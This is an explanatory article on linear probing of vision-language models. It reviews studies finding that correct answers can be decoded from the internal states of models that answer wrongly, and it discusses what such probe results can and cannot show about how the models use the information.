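# Linear probing for correct answers in vision-language models, and why a decodable answer may go unused

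## What a linear probe reads from a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and responds with text. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the network's internal states to predict some property of the input, such as the colour of a car, the number of legs on an animal, or the correct answer to the question. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to find out what information neural networks carry at each stage of processing, and in 2026 several groups used them to study VLM errors. They found that a probe can often recover the correct answer from the internal states of a model that goes on to give a wrong one.

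How strongly the finding suggests that the model had the correct answer available but did not output it depends on where in the model the probe is applied and how later layers use the same information.

### From the image to the answer

Suppose a diagram shows five lettered nodes with an arrow from A to B, and a user asks, "Does the arrow point from A to B?" *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on synthetic diagrams like this, with "forward" and "backward" as the possible answers. Qwen3-VL 8B, the main open model in the experiments, gave the right direction 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

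A vision encoder is a network that cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open VLM that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats as a minimal template for VLMs. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The later LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels a side, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The encoder's patches are 14 pixels wide, so the image becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch on the arrowhead can carry information about nearby nodes.

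A projector then converts these vectors to the width the language model uses. The first LLaVA used a single learned matrix for this, and LLaVA-1.5 used a two-layer network. Some other designs use a resampler, which passes on fewer vectors than the encoder produced (*Paying More Attention to Image*, 2024). The language model receives image information only through the projector, so a probe on the language model cannot find a detail that the encoder or projector has dropped.

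The projected vectors join the vectors for the words of the question in the language model's input sequence. Each place in the sequence is called a position, so a VLM has image positions and text positions. The language model works from left to right, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that when the image precedes the question, the image positions cannot carry any information about what the user asked. However, *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) notes that in practice the image often appears in the middle of the instruction. The words before the image can then affect the image positions.

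The language model processes the sequence in a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector already at that position. A probe reads a hidden state, which is the vector at one layer and one position.

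In the arrow example, the state at the letter B in the question can take in information from the image positions about that part of the diagram. Yoshida and colleagues saw signs of this transfer. For most properties, probes on the text positions became sharply more accurate at the words that name the node or edge in question. Text positions can therefore hold information from the image as well as the text. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) makes the same point about its own experiments, which replaced the states at image and text positions separately.

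The model's answer comes from the last position of the prompt, where an output head multiplies the final hidden state h by a matrix with one row for each token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score for "yes" is u(yes) · h and the score for "no" is u(no) · h, where u(yes) and u(no) are the matching rows of the matrix. If u(no) · h is larger, the model gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", even if h also contains, in some other direction, enough information to work out that the correct answer is "yes".

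### How a probe works

A probe takes a hidden state h, from whichever layer and position the researcher has chosen, and computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights for each label and b has one constant for each label. The result is a probability for every label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote the probe in this form for image classifiers, and it has hardly changed since. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), for example, applies it to a VLM on multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D. The hidden states there have 2,048 dimensions, so the whole probe consists of 4 × 2,048 weights and four constants, 8,196 numbers in all.

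With only two labels the formula becomes simpler. Subtract the "no" row of W from the "yes" row and call the difference w; do the same with the constants and call the difference c. Then

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

If w · h + c is 1.5, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.82. The prediction depends only on the component of the hidden state h along w, the probe's direction. The output head compares "yes" and "no" in the same way, but along the direction u(yes) − u(no), which need not match w.

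To train the probe, researchers run the model on a set of labelled questions, store the hidden states, and adjust W and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights stay frozen. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because a probe takes a measurement without influencing what it measures. Fitting W and b is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The size of the activations can still distort the fit, so *Cosine Misleads* rescales each dimension to a common mean and spread, using only the training examples.

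Accuracy on the training examples is nearly uninformative, because in 2,048 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, even a random one. Accuracy should therefore be reported on held-out examples, which were not used for fitting. The layer should also be chosen without using the test examples, since the best of several dozen layers will look good partly by luck. Dai and colleagues, who had 400 examples in each group, split them into five parts and tested on each in turn, choosing the layer by a further split within the training parts.

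A probe's held-out accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. When labels are equally frequent, guessing gives an accuracy of one divided by the number of labels. In the diagrams of Yoshida and colleagues, that is 50% for the direction of an arrow and 12.5% for the eight node colours. If 70% of the right answers in a test set are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 70%, so a probe has to score higher than that. Some authors instead report the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Information counts as decodable from a hidden state when a probe predicts it on held-out examples better than both chance and baselines such as the constant "yes".

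A linear probe's accuracy reflects how easily a linear classifier can extract information from a layer, and is a poor measure of how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error in naming the object fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer listed. The deeper layers had rearranged information already in the image so that a linear classifier could use it. They could not have added any, because under the data processing inequality each processing step can at best preserve what its input contains about the label. In a VLM, this limit applies to all the positions of a layer taken together. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it from other positions, so a probe on the last position may succeed even though a probe a few layers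 earlier failed.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports five visual concepts on which a VLM answered at least 93% of questions correctly, while none of three linear readouts exceeded 67%. Three of the five concern a part of a person, such as the hair or skin, which covers only a few image patches. The readouts used an average over all the object's patches, which may have diluted information the model could still pick out. The five concepts were selected because they had the largest accuracy gaps in the data, so they show that such cases occur but not how common they are.

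### Where the method comes from

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers, in which Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Others soon did the same with the hidden states of translation systems, and Alain and Bengio developed the idea for computer vision at about the same time. Between 2016 and 2019, probing produced what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a rich catalogue of information present in model activations.

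Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that the probe and the model are disconnected once researchers extract the hidden states. The two are trained on different tasks, so a high probe score shows that the states contain certain information, but not whether the model uses it. Early work had largely assumed that it does.

### Reading a layer through the output head

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, can also read a middle layer, without any training. It applies the model's own output head to that layer's hidden state, as if processing had stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer language model given the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty tokens at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

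On a yes/no question, the logit lens is a linear probe with a fixed direction, u(yes) − u(no), the difference between the output head's vectors for the two answers. The lens isn't trained, so it can't memorise training examples, which removes one large source of false positives. But it can only detect information along that direction, and middle layers may encode information differently. At the last layer and last position, the lens returns the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, whereas a trained probe on the same vector may return the right one.

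Veikherman and colleagues combine both kinds of reading in a method called VELens. For a question about the colour of a yellow car, they apply the output head to each image position that covers the car and count how many competing colour words rank below "yellow". This gives one score per layer, and a small trained classifier uses the scores from all layers to decide whether evidence for "yellow" is present. Because the words come from the model's vocabulary, VELens, unlike an ordinary linear probe, also works for attribute values that were not in the classifier's training data. It separated present from absent evidence better than the linear probes and other readouts they compared it with. Like any probe, though, a logit lens shows only what one can recover from a state, so Barez and colleagues class it as correlational.

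### The argument from decoding to grounded reasoning

The case for hidden knowledge in VLMs usually takes the following course, though few papers spell out all of it:

1. On error trials, that is, on questions that the model answers wrongly, a probe recovers the right answer from a hidden state.
2. So the information is in the state.
3. So the model knows the answer and fails to say it.
4. So the model's reasoning is grounded in the image.

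Only the opening statement is a measurement. Each "so" after it needs evidence that the probe's accuracy does not supply.

Before concluding from a successful probe that the state contains the answer, researchers have to rule out that the probe found it by other means. The probe may have memorised its training examples, which researchers check with control tasks, or learned a cue that only correlates with the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues, whose method relies entirely on probes, write that a probe result "supports but does not prove" the presence of evidence. This is the easiest of the gaps to close, and careful studies close most of it.

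Saying that the model knows the answer is a much stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode it. At a minimum, the model must use the information, so that changing it in the hidden state changes the output in the way its content predicts. Decodable information may lie where no later layer reads it, or it may affect the output scores too weakly to decide the answer. Dai and colleagues met this problem in a task where a model has to choose, from a grid of cards, the one set that satisfies several constraints. With eight cards on the grid, their probes distinguished cards in the solution from the others with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73 on visual input, well above chance. They decline to conclude that the model had solved the task internally, because it may not use what the probes found, and separate guesses about single cards need not add up to a valid set.

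Veikherman and colleagues estimate that in 84.4% of one LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's, the model encoded the necessary evidence but failed to use it. They define any error with the evidence present as a failure of use, and did not trace the evidence through the model. In a separate test, they increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors at twice the rate where VELens had found evidence as where it had not, which is some indication that the evidence was present and usable.

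Direct tests of use intervene in the hidden states, mainly in three ways. Ablation removes or overwrites part of a hidden state to see whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the matching state from a run on another input. Steering adds a chosen direction, often the probe's own w, to a hidden state while the model runs. Results vary, so use has to be shown case by case. Belinkov's survey describes one group that used a probe to alter a language model's states and improved its handling of grammatical number. Another group removed the information its probes had found and saw that high probe accuracy did not always mean a large loss in performance. For VLMs, Yoshida and colleagues report that the decodable signals contribute to the model's predictions for some properties of their diagrams, but do not claim this for all.

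The last inference is that the answer is grounded, meaning that it depends on the relevant content of the image. A correct answer may not be grounded. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked a small Qwen model to count things such as an animal's legs, first in normal pictures and then in versions with the count altered, such as an ostrich with three legs. The model got 138 of the 197 normal pictures right, but only 6 of the altered ones. For most of the normal pictures, the right answer could therefore have come from the language prior, the answer a model favours from the text and its training whatever the image shows. Establishing grounding requires changing the image and checking whether the answer changes to match, which a probe on the hidden states does not do.

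The inference that the model's answer was grounded in the image is even weaker on error trials, because any evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't use counts against it. If the hidden state contained the correct answer and the model failed to use it, then the answer it gave depended little or not at all on the visual evidence for the correct one.

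## Correct answers decoded from models that answer wrongly

Studies of hidden answers in VLMs usually compare how often a probe predicts the right answer from the model's internal states with how often the model gives that answer. Five groups made this comparison in 2025 and 2026, and each found cases where the probe did better, on some tasks by more than 80 percentage points. The meaning of this gap depends on where the probe is placed in the model, which varied across the studies. A probe on the vision encoder shows only that the encoder's output contains the information the question asks about, while a probe on the last position of the prompt reads states much closer to the model's answer.

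### Between the vision encoder and the reply

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open VLMs with the vision encoders they contain. The comparison used six vision-centric tasks, such as estimating depth or choosing which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The researchers read the encoder's answer directly from its features and gave the VLM the same problem as a multiple-choice question. The VLMs did far worse than their encoders, often close to chance. According to the paper's poster, the VLMs' choices also resembled those of blind baselines, which answer without the image.

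Probes on the visual representations at every layer of the model were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information does not fade on its way through. Fu and colleagues also used prompt-tuning to test whether the questions were poorly worded. They placed one, five or ten extra vectors, trained on the task, in front of the input, which amounts to searching for the best possible preamble. Accuracy rose a little and stopped improving after one to five vectors. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately. Training the language model produced the largest gain in accuracy, the largest reduction in the bias of its multiple-choice answers and the largest improvement in its attention over the image. They concluded that the language model is the bottleneck, because it makes poor use of visual information that is easily accessible throughout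 the VLM.

The prompt-tuning result is useful because the trained vectors give the VLM some of the supervision that a probe gets. If the model had needed only a clearer request, a few vectors should have closed most of the gap. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because it shows that a language model can learn to use the information, but not whether the original model used it slightly or not at all.

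Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, looked for where the information is lost. They trained linear probes on the encoder's output (the visual space), the projector's output (the text space) and the language model's output (the response space), and also scored the written answers. The input to each probe was the average of all the vectors for an image. Four of the seven model families they tested generate text and allow the full comparison: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT.

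With 15 everyday object classes, LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy fell only slightly between the encoder and the written answers. The encoder probe scored 96.8%, the projector probe 95.8%, the output probe 91.1% and the written answers 90.2%. With 15 dog breeds, the encoder and projector probes still scored 91.9% and 88.7%, but the output probe fell to 25.9% and the written answers to 19.9%. Guessing would give about 7%. For counting one to four objects, the drop was between these two, from 93.0% for the encoder probe to 81.0% for the written answers.

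The dog breeds are a poor example of a decodable answer going unused, because the breed was no longer easy to decode at the output, where the probe did nearly as badly as the written answers. The language model had either lost the information or turned it into a form that the probe could not read, although averaging over the output tokens may explain part of the drop. InstructBLIP on the everyday objects is a better example, since its output probe reached 95.0% and its written answers only 70.0%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this difference to weaker instruction training, which left the model less able to put the answer into words.

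They suspect that the training data caused the wrong answers about dog breeds. Only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning set concern fine-grained dog breeds, so the language model had little chance to learn which visual features go with which name. They also gave the task without the pictures to Vicuna, a language model of the kind used in LLaVA-1.5. It got 11.6% right, so the language prior contributed few of the correct answers, though it could still have contributed many of the wrong ones.

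On spatial relations, the pattern reversed. The encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 50.5% on whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, while the written answers scored 74.0%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss. But the language model receives the image only through the encoder, and Vicuna without the image scored 25.6%, about chance, so the encoder's output must have contained more spatial information than the probe found. The probe probably missed it because averaging over all patches discards much of the information about where things are. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested three VLMs with CLIP encoders and likewise found that a language model can make up for weaknesses in the visual features.

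### Probes inside the language model

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of the language model in three larger VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. The probes predicted "yes" or "no" on four tasks. These covered colours and shapes in simple pictures, whether a word in an image matched a given spelling, whether a red box on a page marked a certain component (such as a title), and how elements of a chart compared. The first three tasks each had 100,000 training and 10,000 test examples, and the chart task had 74,913 and 6,111.

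The group compared probes on four inputs at each layer: the average over image positions, the average over text positions, the average over all positions, and the last position alone. Probes on the image positions mostly scored near chance (50%), as expected when the image comes before the question. Probes on the last position gave the best results across many tasks and models, often at a middle layer.

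For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the best probe on the last position reached 92.8% on colours and shapes, against 68.0% for the model's replies. On page components the figures were 92.9% and 66.5%, on spelling 79.8% and 54.4%, and on charts 70.5% and 63.3%. These accuracies cover all questions, but they also imply a minimum for the error trials. Suppose the probe is right on a share P of the questions and the model on a share M. Even if every mistake of the probe falls on a question that the model also gets wrong, the probe is right on at least

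(P − M) / (1 − M)

of the model's errors. That is 77% for colours and shapes and 79% for page components. For spelling the minimum is 56%, and for charts 19%. A coin toss would be right on about half of the errors in a yes/no task, so the spelling result is only weak evidence of a hidden answer, and the chart result is none.

The choice of questions also affects the gap. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the 22% of questions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, had answered wrongly. The 32B model belongs to the same family and may have similar weaknesses, so it could be more accurate on ordinary documents. In the spelling task, the wrong spellings were the smaller model's own misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". A probe could learn that odd spellings usually mean "no" without using the image, and comparing its accuracy with the 50% chance level would not reveal this.

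The probe was also trained on 100,000 labelled examples, while the VLM received only an instruction. When the group fine-tuned all layers of the language model on each task, its accuracy on colours and shapes rose from 68.0% to 92.3%, and its gap with the probe shrank from 24.8 to 4.3 points. On page components, the model's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 83.4%, while the probe's stayed at 92.9%. Much of the original gap therefore came from a lack of training on the task, and the model could improve without its states becoming easier to decode. A gap remained on all four tasks, ranging from 4.3 points on colours and shapes to 16.3 on spelling. Fine-tuning selected layers often worked better than fine-tuning all of them. On page components, training the lower layers and then the middle ones reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

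Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used probes to sort errors by their cause. They generated sets of traffic scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The scenes in each set differ in only one respect: whether an object is present, how many objects there are, where one object stands relative to another, or which way an object faces. They then trained linear probes to tell the versions apart at every layer of the encoder, projector and language model. The study covers five VLMs, one of them in two training variants, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters because the computers in cars cannot run larger ones.

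Theodoridis and colleagues could decode an object's presence from the middle layers of the encoder through to the last layer of the language model, but they found no consistent direction for orientation in any model. Sometimes a model answered wrongly even though the probe could decode the concept. They call this a cognitive failure and attribute it to a poor match between the visual information and the meaning of the words. They call an error a perceptual failure if the necessary information is not linearly encoded. The concepts quickly became harder to decode as the object's distance increased, so a VLM may fail on a nearby pedestrian and a distant one for different reasons.

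The matched scenes are a clear improvement on ordinary photographs because they prevent a probe from relying on differences in the background. However, the probe results do not fully justify the two labels. The information may still be present in a "perceptual failure", because Theodoridis and colleagues found that, at short distances, some spatial concepts were implicit in the spatial layout of the encoder's representation. "Cognitive failure" covers every error where the probe succeeds, whether the later layers failed to use the information, processed it incorrectly or gave it too little weight.

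### True counts in errors that follow the language prior

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the true count was decodable on trials where the model miscounted their edited pictures, such as the three-legged ostrich, by giving the familiar count expected from the language prior.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear probe for each layer of the VLM, always on the activations at the last position of the prompt. Each probe is a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 32 units, that gives a probability for every count from 1 to 9. It can detect combinations of features that a linear probe would miss, but it may also compute more of the count itself. The training set consisted of ordinary photographs for counting objects, limited to those the VLM had counted correctly (19,753 for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 21,705 for the 7B version).

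The training set contained none of the edited pictures, so the probes could not have memorised their answers. In the training photographs, however, the true count always matched the model's answer, so a probe could have learned to predict either. On the edited pictures, where the two differ, probes at intermediate layers often favoured the true count, but in the late layers they increasingly favoured the familiar count, which the model went on to give.

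Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happened among the errors in which the model gave the familiar count. They looked for an intermediate layer where the probe gave the true count a probability above 50%, before the familiar count became dominant for good. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out examples. Such a layer existed in 49.8% of these errors for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model.

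Zhou and colleagues do not report the comparison rate needed to interpret these figures, such as how often the probes favour "three" at some layer when the ostrich has two legs. Because a single qualifying layer is enough, the true count has several chances to pass 50%, and the probe results in the examples they show fluctuate strongly between layers. The 90% threshold also refers to accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the probes may be less accurate on edited ones. Even taken at face value, the figures show no strong sign of the true count in about half of the 3B model's errors.

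A test on 197 matched pairs of normal and edited pictures examined whether the decoded count had anything to do with the model's answer. At each layer, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the probe's score for the familiar count from its score for the edited count. They call this difference the margin, s. The effect of the edit on the probe is

u = s(edited picture) − s(normal picture)

They calculated the corresponding change M from the model's own output scores. If the model bases its answer on what the probe detects, pairs with a large u should also have a large M.

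In the 3B model, an increase of one standard deviation in u at layers 12 to 23 was associated with an increase of only 0.12 in M. At layers 24 to 35, the increase in M was 0.88, or 0.91 with the question rephrased as a command. The link also strengthened late in the 7B model and LLaVA-1.6 7B, starting 59% and 77% of the way through the language model, respectively. A strong link in the last layers is unsurprising, because the model computes its output scores from the final state. The weak link in earlier layers is more informative, but the probes may account for part of it. Their accuracy rose sharply only after layer 16, and a noisy measurement of u lowers the estimated slope.

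Zhou and colleagues also used activation patching, in the 3B model only, to test whether the model uses the decodable answer. They took the model's state at the last prompt position from the run on the edited picture and swapped it into the run on the normal picture, one layer at a time. A swap at the final layer reproduces the output for the edited picture, so the 0.30 by which it moved the margin is the whole average effect of the edit. That shift multiplies the odds of the true count over the familiar one by only about 1.35. A swap after layer 26 moved the margin by 0.067, about a fifth of the total, and a swap after layer 27 moved it by 0.223, about three quarters. Nearly all of the increase between these two swaps came from the attention step in layer 27.

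The intermediate states at the last position had little influence on the answer, although the true count was often decodable from them. This is much better evidence of unused information than a difference between two accuracies, but it applies only to that position. The swap left the image and question positions as they were for the normal picture, and later layers could use those again. The jump in the attention step suggests that much of the information about the edit reaches the last position from other positions in later layers.

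### The case for a failure to use what the model sees

Only Zhou and colleagues replaced hidden states to see whether the output would change. The other four groups compared probe results with the models' answers, and two of them also used fine-tuning.

| Study | Models | Task, probe label and examples | Layer and position | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy | Test of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
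| Fu and colleagues | Open VLMs and their encoders | Right answer on six vision-centric tasks, including depth and matching points | Visual representations at every layer | Similar to the encoder's | Often near chance | No direct test; prompt-tuning and fine-tuning |
| Chandhok and colleagues | Seven families; figures for LLaVA-1.5 7B | Dog breed, 15 classes; 1,500 training and 1,300 test images (also objects, birds, counts, positions) | Outputs of encoder, projector and language model, each averaged | 91.9%, 88.7% and 25.9% | 19.9% | None |
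| Theodoridis and colleagues | Five VLMs under 4B, one in two variants | Presence, count, spatial relation or orientation in matched simulated scenes | Every layer of encoder, projector and language model | Presence consistently decodable; no explicit direction for orientation | Some wrong answers despite a decodable concept | None |
| Kawasaki and colleagues | Three VLMs, 13B to 32B; figures for Qwen2.5-VL 32B | "Yes" or "no" on colours and shapes, spelling, page components, charts; 6,111 to 10,000 test examples each | Best layer, last position | 92.8%, 79.8%, 92.9%, 70.5% | 68.0%, 54.4%, 66.5%, 63.3% | No direct test; fine-tuning |
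| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, LLaVA-1.6 7B | Count from 1 to 9 in edited pictures; 197 matched pairs | Every layer, last prompt position; nonlinear probes | True count above 50% probability in 49.8% (3B) and 62.5% (7B) of errors that follow the prior | 6 of 197 edited pictures (3B) | State swaps, 3B only |

The authors argue that the VLMs take in enough visual information but fail to use it. The necessary information reaches the language model, and changes there repair many of the errors. The errors also tend to follow what the text suggests. The multiple-choice answers in *Hidden in plain sight* resemble those of blind baselines, and the small Qwen model usually gave the familiar count. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, support the argument without using probes. They used attention in the deep layers to find the image regions with the relevant evidence,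 then highlighted those regions by masking. Accuracy improved in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Since this involved no training, the models must already have been able to use the evidence when it stood out more.

It is less clear how much information remains at the end of the language model. Chandhok and colleagues' output probes could rarely identify dog breeds. Theodoridis and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2024) as finding that probes on the last layer classified images about as well as the vision encoder, but Chandhok and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that such probes did worse than CLIP.

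Saying that a model fails to use the information can also be too strong. In the swap experiment, the edit moved the 3B model's scores towards the true count, but usually by too little to change the answer. A model that ignored the information altogether could have the same overall accuracies, so several other groups that found decodable answers behind wrong replies have intervened in the hidden states. Yoshida and colleagues removed decoded information in their diagram study, *Encoded but Disconnected* used swaps between inputs, and *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* used steering.

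All of this evidence comes from open models because probing requires access to the hidden states, which is why Chandhok and colleagues excluded GPT-4V and Gemini. Most of the models are small, and the largest with results in these studies has 34 billion parameters. They are also fairly old, with LLaVA-1.5 dating from 2023 and Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 from 2025. On the dog breeds, the written accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT rose from 31.0% at 7 billion parameters to 49.4% at 34 billion, while the accuracy of its encoder probe stayed at about 91%. The gap narrowed from 59 to 42 points, so the figures for small models may overstate the gap in larger ones.

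## How an answer can be decodable and still go unused

If a question about an image has a definite answer, the image and the question together determine it. When a diagram shows an arrow from A to B, for example, the pixels contain that fact before the VLM processes them. The input therefore contains the right answer even on trials where the model gets it wrong, so finding that answer somewhere inside the network is less surprising than it sounds. A probe can also show that a layer holds the information in an easily readable form, but not whether the rest of the model uses it.

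### What the pixels already settle

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this argument in terms of mutual information. Let T be the label and R the hidden state. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. A yes/no label with equally frequent answers has an uncertainty of one bit. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the expected log loss of any probe is at least as large, so a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If its log loss on new examples is 0.4 bits, the state contains at least 0.6 bits about a balanced yes/no label.

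By the data processing inequality, a network's activations can contain no more information about the label than the image and question do. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a series of vectors, keeps all of the sentence's information about any label if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because the sentence could then in principle be reconstructed from them. They consider this assumption mild. It can fail in a VLM, for instance where a projector outputs fewer numbers than it receives. Where it holds, a powerful enough probe with enough training data would find the answer at every layer, whether or not the model answered correctly, so the probe's success would reflect the task and reveal nothing about the network.

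The argument leaves out how easily a probe can extract information, which affected the results of Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors also determine the word, so they cannot contain less information than fastText's. Yet the estimate of that information was lower for BERT in six of the languages, because a probe with limited training data could not extract it as well. They therefore ask for a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

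Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose such a measure. One of their examples is an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are useless without the key. Their measure starts from a family V of allowed predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is the quantity a linear probe estimates if V contains only linear classifiers. Processing X can increase usable information, but not mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message increases usable information, and *Data Checklist* (2024)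 notes that such gains are compatible with the data processing inequality.

Suppose, for example, that a state contains two features, x and y, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is "yes" when they match. Together they determine the answer, but neither is informative alone. A linear classifier minimizes its log loss by giving both answers a probability of 50%, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer adds the product x × y as a third feature, the linearly usable information rises to one bit, even though the layer has added no new information about the image.

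Belinkov's criticism that the probe and the model are disconnected fits this framework. Training selects the probe from all linear classifiers to perform one task, but the layers after the probed state are fixed and may use that state for something else.

### States that nothing reads

The architecture alone guarantees that the information in some hidden states goes unused, such as the last layer's outputs at the image positions. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* explains that the output head receives only the last layer's output at the last position. Attention in the last layer can still bring information to that position from the image positions, but it uses the layer's inputs, not its outputs. Replacing all the outputs at the image positions with zeros would therefore not change any next-token probability.

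The logit lens can still often identify, from these states, the object that an image position covers. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* reports that it works much better at the last layer than at the input. A probe at these positions could be right every time, even when the model answers incorrectly, while the states it reads have no effect on the model's answer.

The object's identity may still have influenced the answer, because earlier layers could have copied it from the same positions to the text. Only the copy in the final states is unused. A claim about use therefore has to specify a layer and a position. Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer, but the results from the last layer cannot show whether the model uses the information. A state with two layers after it has two attention steps left to reach the last position, so there are fewer possible routes to the answer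 towards the end of the network.

The output head does use the final state at the last position, but the choice between "yes" and "no" depends only on that state's component along u(yes) − u(no), the difference between the output head's vectors for the two words. In Qwen3-VL 4B the states have 2,560 dimensions, which leaves 2,559 that can hold other information without affecting which word scores higher. The normalisation before the output head does not change this. Its fixed weights can be treated as part of the output head, and its only other effect is to multiply the whole vector by a positive factor, which can change the size of the difference between the scores but not its sign.

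A study at Apple measured how much information a model holds beyond its scores for "yes" and "no". In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three VLMs computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict that object's properties from the hidden states and from the output scores. For Qwen3-VL 8B, a probe on the best layer's hidden state identified which of eight colours the object had in 83% of cases. A probe using only the scores for "yes" and "no" was right in 16% of cases, close to the 12% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% when the probe used the scores of as many top-scoring tokens as the model has layers.

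The output head computes all these scores from the final state at the last position, so that state must contain the colour, mostly in directions that the yes/no comparison does not use. Some of the colour information may come from the text, since some questions named the colour to identify the object. The two answer scores carry little of this information, wherever it came from.

### A state of two numbers

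An answer can also reach a part of the model that responds to it and still lose. Let the hidden state be h = (a, b), where a is the true answer, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and b is the language prior, which is positive when it favours "yes". The model's answer is the sign of

0.2a + b

On a trial with a = +1 and b = −0.5, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the model wrongly answers "no". A linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers a perfectly on this trial and every other. If a researcher flips a to −1, the score falls by 0.4 to −0.7, as expected from what a represents, but the answer is still "no".

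Suppose that b varies evenly between −1 and 1, whatever the true answer. The model is then right 60% of the time and the probe 100%. Flipping a changes the answer only when b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which happens on 20% of trials, and the model was already right on all of these. On an error trial, flipping a pushes the score further towards the wrong answer. A researcher who counted changed answers on error trials would find none and might conclude that the model ignores a. Tracking the margin between two scores, as Zhou and colleagues did in their counting study, can detect such an effect.

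The same error can have three different causes, depending on the weight on a. In each row of the table, the model answers "no" when a = +1 and b = −0.5, even though the probe decodes a correctly.

| Status of a | Model's score | Original score | After flipping a | After tripling a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | b | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Misaligned (here with the sign reversed) | −0.2a + b | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
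| Outvoted | 0.2a + b | −0.3 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

When information in a state has no effect on the scores, either no later computation receives the state, as with the final states at image positions, or the computations that receive it give the information no weight.

Misaligned information lies along a different direction from the one later layers read to get the answer. The reversed sign in the table is an extreme case, in which strengthening *a* makes the error worse. The two directions can also be nearly perpendicular, so that later layers pick up little of the signal. In 2,560 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.02, so a layer reading along one would pick up about 2% of a signal along the other.

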